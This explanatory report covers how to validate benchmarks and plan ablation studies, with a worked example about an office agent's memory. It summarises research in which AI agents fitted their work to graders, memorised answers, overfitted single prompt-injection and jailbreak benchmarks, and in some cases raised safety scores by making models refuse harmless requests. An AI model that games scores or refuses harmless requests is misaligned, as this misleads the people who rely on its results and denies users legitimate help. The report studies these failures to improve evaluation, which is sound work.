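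They also say that their other system could not show metric fixation because it had only one target. A single target can also be wrong, and the fault would be harder to notice without a second measure to compare it with. In that system, however, the agent did more than optimise its score. It found that only about 17% of books had the data needed for recommendations and, unasked, built an alternative for the rest. Its instructions happened to include statistics that revealed the gap.

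The final coherence score was 2.1 times that of the hand-tuned version. Nobody has yet checked whether customers benefit, though online trials are under way.

### Are sealed tests and audits enough?

The case for relying on sealed tests and audits is that they dealt with most of the problems the agents introduced. Agent4Sci's auditors found no gaming, the agents in the competitions kept improving, and Codex stopped memorising answers. In the Quran experiment, Codex's extra tuning on the visible recordings seems to have wasted effort but done no harm. People had to choose a sensible target long before agents ran experiments, and they can still do so before an experiment starts.

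A separate AI critic may help with part of that choice. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points about each project. In every run, these points changed how the agent compared or measured its results, for instance by making it count false alarms and misses on later years' data. They never changed the agent's choice of question.

The argument against relying on a hidden test is that it usually shares the visible test's faults. In the invented example, change B improved only the answer format, but it would also gain eight points on hidden questions, and an auditor would find no misconduct. Fei and colleagues similarly argue that adding an external metric changes the form of the failure, because agents then fit their work to the grader. They recommend a check, outside the agent's control, of whether the method supports the conclusion.

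This objection may apply to Agent4Sci's results. Its largest gain, 64% on a benchmark of electrical power flow, came partly from training the model directly on the evaluation measure. That is legitimate, and the measure reflects real physical laws, but the sealed test can't show how much the gain would help someone who runs a power grid. When the researchers gave Claude Opus extra research instructions, some of its best models took more than ten times as long to run, which the accuracy scores don't take into account. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a better test score is imperfect evidence of scientific progress.

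The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no system from the language-model era that optimised an externally validated measure. The one validated example it includes predates that era.

The evidence for sealing mostly concerns whether a gain carries over to new data with the same scoring. A sealed test covers much of the extra risk from using an agent if the team has already checked its benchmark, but otherwise it can make a gain from a grading fault look more trustworthy. At Amazon, people reviewing the results between runs caught the agent's excessive focus on coherence.

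## Which checks to make before an ablation study, and in what order

Benchmark papers often give little evidence that anyone has checked the benchmark, so a team planning an ablation usually has to do it itself.

### What published benchmarks and ablations include

Bean and colleagues measured how common this evidence is. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then picked 445 benchmarks from those articles and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

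| What the paper includes | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the target capability | 78.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a high estimate because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The figures are also approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that means they would give the same answer about 76% of the time. Some teams may also have run checks they didn't publish. Even so, statistical tests are clearly rare.

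An ablation also needs the right control. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined this in tabular learning, where a model predicts an outcome from the columns of a table. To find out whether a model benefits from knowing what the columns mean, researchers often shuffle the column names and see if accuracy falls. But wrong names can mislead a model, so the fall may come from the harm they do. Comparing both versions with a neutral reference, such as meaningless labels, separates the two effects:

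correct − shuffled = (correct − neutral) + (neutral − shuffled)

On a credit dataset, a model scored 0.066 higher with correct names than with shuffled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.003 lower with correct names than with neutral labels, so the whole gap came from the shuffled names lowering the score.

Sheem and colleagues then audited 25 ablation comparisons from nine published studies, 18 of which explicitly claimed that a component improved prediction. To support that claim, the control has to remove the component, leave all other information and its format unchanged, and use the same model and training procedure. One of the 18 clearly met all three conditions. Eleven failed at least one, and the papers gave too little detail to judge the other six.

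The two coders initially agreed poorly on whether a control preserved the other information (0.265 on a similar scale), so they replaced that question with six specific checks and recoded everything. Sheem and colleagues don't treat the audit as an estimate for the whole literature. A component with a poor control may still be useful.

They also found that a component's benefit depends on what the model can work out without it. The average benefit of meaningful column names fell from 0.088 to 0.007 as the model received more labelled examples. So an ablation result may not hold once the rest of the system improves.

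### Checklists and official guidance

In an eight-part checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the capability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistical tests, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but recommend publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each omission. The checklist also works for existing benchmarks.

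In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released similar advice for public comment in a draft called AI 800-2. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three groups of voluntary practices, for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, read test items where possible, and calculate how many items they need. It also advises them to start with small runs, read transcripts, and compare an AI judge's decisions with people's on a representative sample.

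The network also suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. On a 300-task benchmark, that leaves 60 to 90 tasks for the reported result. If two versions of a system disagree on 10% of 75 tasks, one run of each can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about ten points. The guidance says the number of items matters more than the percentage, but a team running an ablation would need to plan for this limit.

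Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends more emphasis on repeated runs and reworded prompts. The researchers had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs. On τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, grading errors made agents look worse at predicting their own success, because an agent that was confident and right could be marked wrong and appear overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, measured self-prediction improved for almost every agent. This is a good reason to fix grading errors before studying how consistently a system behaves.

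The network's document leaves open which checks evaluators should prioritise when they can't afford them all.

### Validation before an automated search

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) did much of this validation before letting AI agents optimise anything. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and following malicious instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training a model for about half an hour and reading the score.

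Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its items and 25 model responses. They accepted it only if it met four conditions:

- The answers in the key were correct.
- It differed from the other benchmarks for the same behaviour in subject, source, scoring or type of interaction.
- The responses showed the behaviour itself, and not a misunderstanding of the test.
- It ran in about 30 minutes, if necessary in a shortened form.

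The untrained model also had to score between 5% and 90%, and the benchmark needed at least 25 separately graded cases. These requirements are modest. If one item in ten is faulty, a sample of 25 has about a 7% chance of containing no faulty items, and a score near 50% on 25 cases has a standard error of ten percentage points. The average benchmark in the study was larger, with about 200 examples.

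The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 53% with an ordinary mean but zero with a geometric mean.

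To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues ran a team of agents on just one prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that the agents hadn't optimised for. Three larger experiments on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) had similar results: each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference on average on benchmarks the team hadn't seen. Some methods also raised the score by making the model refuse harmless requests, which the researchers had set up a separate check to catch.

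In the main experiments, the researchers hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of failure with different material, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose which leading methods to study further, so those scores could no longer serve as an independent test of the chosen methods. They tested these methods with Petri instead, an audit in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

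The audit also showed that higher benchmark scores eventually stopped helping much. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.5 for a middling method, and only slightly further, to 2.1, for the winner. On deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each behaviour and don't claim to know why the gains levelled off.

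The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150. This is good evidence that the whole automated process beats a single human attempt, but it doesn't show that a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one.

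The study still had two measurement problems. Its check for lost abilities could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them, yet every method passed the check. A fall in all ten is unlikely to be chance, so the methods probably did some harm.

The other problem was in an ablation of the agents' own research system. The full system closed 23.3% of the gap, while a version with a saved literature review but no internet access closed 29.4%. It is hard to see why losing the internet would help. Each version had only one run, and Chen and colleagues report that results varied more between repeated runs than between versions. They had validated the benchmarks, but one run per version was too few to rank the components.

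### A worked example: does memory help an agent?

Suppose a team has built an AI agent for office work, such as finding unpaid invoices and emailing the customers. A memory component lets the agent save notes and look them up later. The agent scores about 60% on the team's benchmark of 300 tasks, and the team plans an ablation to decide whether to keep the memory. All the numbers in this example are invented.

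**Defining the claim.** The team writes down that it is looking for a gain of three percentage points in the share of office tasks completed, since a smaller gain wouldn't justify the cost of the memory. For the version without memory, it removes the memory tool and its instructions but keeps the same model, other tools and limit on how much text the agent can read at once. It doesn't fill the memory with notes from another task because, like shuffled column names, wrong notes could mislead the agent. It also sets aside 60 new tasks, written by other people, for a final test.

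The team reads 50 random tasks and finds that four are broken, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 19%. If 19% of all tasks were broken and the two versions' pass rates on those tasks differed by ten points, the comparison would be off by 1.9 points, which is too much when the team is looking for a three-point gain. Two of the four broken tasks refer to missing files, so the team searches all 300 tasks for the same fault and repairs the 11 cases it finds. It fixes the other two broken tasks by hand.

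The readers also notice that 30 of the 50 tasks require information from much earlier in the task. If the memory helps only on those tasks, a three-point gain overall requires a five-point gain on them, which is plausible. If only five tasks had needed such information, the memory would have had to add 30 points on them, and the team should have looked for another benchmark.

**The team runs an agent that does nothing.** It passes 21 tasks. In 15 of them, doing nothing is correct, for example because an invoice is a duplicate. The other six have faulty grading, which the team repairs. The team reports the 15 separately because an agent that gives up sooner would do better on them. It also runs the normal agent once with the early documents hidden. The agent passes only one of the 30 tasks that readers had judged to depend on earlier information, so the readers were probably right.

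The team submits the benchmark's reference solutions, which pass on 293 tasks, and repairs the other seven tasks. For 30 tasks, it also writes a correct answer in a different form and an answer that is slightly wrong. Three of the correct answers fail because the grading program accepts dates only in the form 2026-03-14. The memory stores dates in that form and the agent copies them into its replies, so this fault would have made the memory look more useful than it is. After fixing it, the team reruns the do-nothing agent to check that the new rule isn't too lenient.

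To check whether people can solve the tasks with the information the agent gets, the team asks six office workers to attempt 30 of the 250 tasks that nobody has read, with two people on each task. For 27 of the tasks, at least one of the two people succeeds. Of the other three, two are just difficult, but one requires "the usual discount", which no document gives, so the team adds the missing information. The team doesn't need a precise human average for this check.

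To check whether the result depends on how the instructions are worded, the team writes two alternative sets and runs both versions of the agent once with each of the three wordings. The scores are 61%, 59% and 62% with memory, and 58%, 57% and 51% without it. The 51% could be chance, but the transcripts show that the software for the version without memory cuts off the list of attachments to make room for the last wording, which is longer. The team fixes this bug, which would have exaggerated the memory's benefit.

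One check is to **repeat the runs**. Three more runs with memory bring the total to six, and the six scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. By the formula given earlier, detecting a three-point difference takes about 11 runs of each version. A single run of each could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points or more.

Six runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The true standard deviation could be between 1.6 and 6.1 points, so the team might need anywhere from 5 to 66 runs of each version. It therefore updates the estimate as more runs come in, without looking at which version is ahead. If 11 runs of each version are too many, four of each would be enough to detect a five-point difference.

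**Planting a known difference** tests whether the team can detect one. In 11 runs, a weaker model handles a random tenth of the tasks, which should lower the overall score by about three points. The team should detect a fall of this size about 80% of the time, so missing it once wouldn't prove much. The team could then try a six-point fall, which it should almost always detect. Missing that too would suggest a fault in the software or the analysis.

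**One-time held-out test.** The team now runs the ablation, then tests both versions on the 60 tasks it set aside. With so few tasks, 11 runs of each version could reliably detect only a gain of about 6.7 points, so the team plans 55, which takes as many attempts as 11 runs of the full benchmark. If the gain disappears on the held-out tasks, the team can still report it for the original 300 tasks, but can't claim that the memory helps with office work more generally. Once the team changes the agent in response to these results, it needs new tasks for the next final test. Governments can also provide hidden tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that evaluates models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text.

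The next table gives a rule for each step. The thresholds are judgements based on the three-point target, and another team might reasonably choose different ones.

| Check | Approximate cost | Stop if | Repair if | Proceed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the claim | An afternoon | No result would change the decision | The two versions differ in more than memory | The claim, control and target effect are in writing |
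| Read 50 tasks | 25 hours | Over ten are broken, or very few need memory | Faults could shift the comparison by over a point | The remaining faults are few and affect both versions alike |
| Do-nothing agent | Minutes, plus 300 attempts with documents hidden | Most tasks reward inaction | It passes tasks that require action | It passes only where inaction is right |
| Reference solutions | 15 hours | Nobody can correct the grading | A right answer fails or a wrong one passes | All known answers get the right verdict |
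| Human sample | 45 hours | People can't solve most tasks with the information given | Some tasks lack information | People solve most tasks |
| Rewording | 1,800 attempts | The gain reverses in repeated tests | A score moves by over seven points because of a fault | The gain is similar across wordings |
| Repeated runs | 900 attempts | The team can't afford enough runs for any useful effect | Time-outs or crashes add noise | The planned runs can detect three points |
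| Planted difference | 3,300 attempts | A six-point fall stays hidden and nobody can explain why | The team finds a fault in its software or analysis | The fall is detectable and about the right size |
| Held-out test | 6,600 attempts | The gain disappears, so drop the general claim | The result is too uncertain, so add runs | The gain is similar |

### Why this order

Most of the early checks take little effort, and failing one can make the whole experiment pointless. More runs won't fix a benchmark in which few tasks require memory, and if the grading favours one version, they will only measure that advantage more precisely. Too much noise is less serious because the benchmark may still detect larger effects, and a failed held-out test rules out only the broader claim.

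Some checks also depend on earlier ones. Repairing the grading can change both the scores and their variation, so a team that measured noise first might have to measure it again. The human sample comes after the reference solutions so that nobody spends 45 hours on tasks with faulty grading. The team can skip the human sample if the reference solutions came from people who had only the information the agent gets.

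Some of these checks can be done in a different order. Running the do-nothing agent takes less time than reading 50 tasks, so it could come first, although its passes are easier to interpret after the reading. A rough sample-size calculation takes minutes and fits with defining the claim. If the team would need hundreds of runs, there is no reason to start reading tasks.

### Is validation too slow?

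In the example, the first four checks need 300 attempts and just over 40 hours of work. The 300 attempts are less than 5% of the 6,600 that the ablation needs (22 runs of 300 tasks). Even if the chance of a fault that would ruin the ablation were only one in 20, these checks would save slightly more computation on average than they use. A researcher might still object that models change every few weeks and that all the checks would take longer than the ablation itself. The first four might not be worth the staff time for a single ablation, but most of the work carries over to later experiments on the same benchmark.

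The objection is stronger for the later checks, because the rewording and planted-difference tests add another 5,100 attempts, almost as many as the ablation. For a small, easily reversed change, the first four checks and a realistic estimate of the noise are probably enough. The full set makes more sense when the result will guide months of work, or when an AI agent will run hundreds of experiments against the same score.

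Another objection, with a lot of truth in it, is that people learn whether a test is valid only by using it. OpenAI, for example, later found faults in SWE-bench Verified that the original reviewers had missed. Cronbach and Meehl also saw validation as a continuing process, in which each new result can change what a score means.

But many serious faults, such as SpreadsheetBench's treatment of formulas, would show up in a single test. Using the benchmark also reveals faults only if someone looks for them, and people are less likely to look when scores are rising. A team can learn more from using it by storing the result for every task, reading transcripts from both successes and failures, and investigating any gain much larger than expected.

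### When to validate again

The do-nothing agent and the reference solutions are worth rerunning after any change to the grading program, the agent's software or the output format. Both runs take minutes, so the team can automate them.

A new model requires more checks because it may have seen the tasks during training, find shortcuts that the old model missed, or vary more between runs. The benchmark may also become too easy. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need to be selected again for each model as capabilities improve. Broken tasks also matter more at high scores. If 15 of the 300 office tasks still reject all correct work, they account for an eighth of the failures at a score of 60%, but half of them at 90%. The team should then read every task that the agent keeps failing.

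Long optimisation can also make an initially sound benchmark less reliable. After every few dozen accepted changes, the team could test the current system on new tasks and compare its gain there with its gain on the benchmark. If the benchmark gain is much larger, the team should look for the cause before accepting more changes.

A new claim means starting again from the first step, even if nothing else has changed. To test whether memory makes the agent faster, the team can keep the repaired tasks, but it needs a new measure, target effect and noise estimate.
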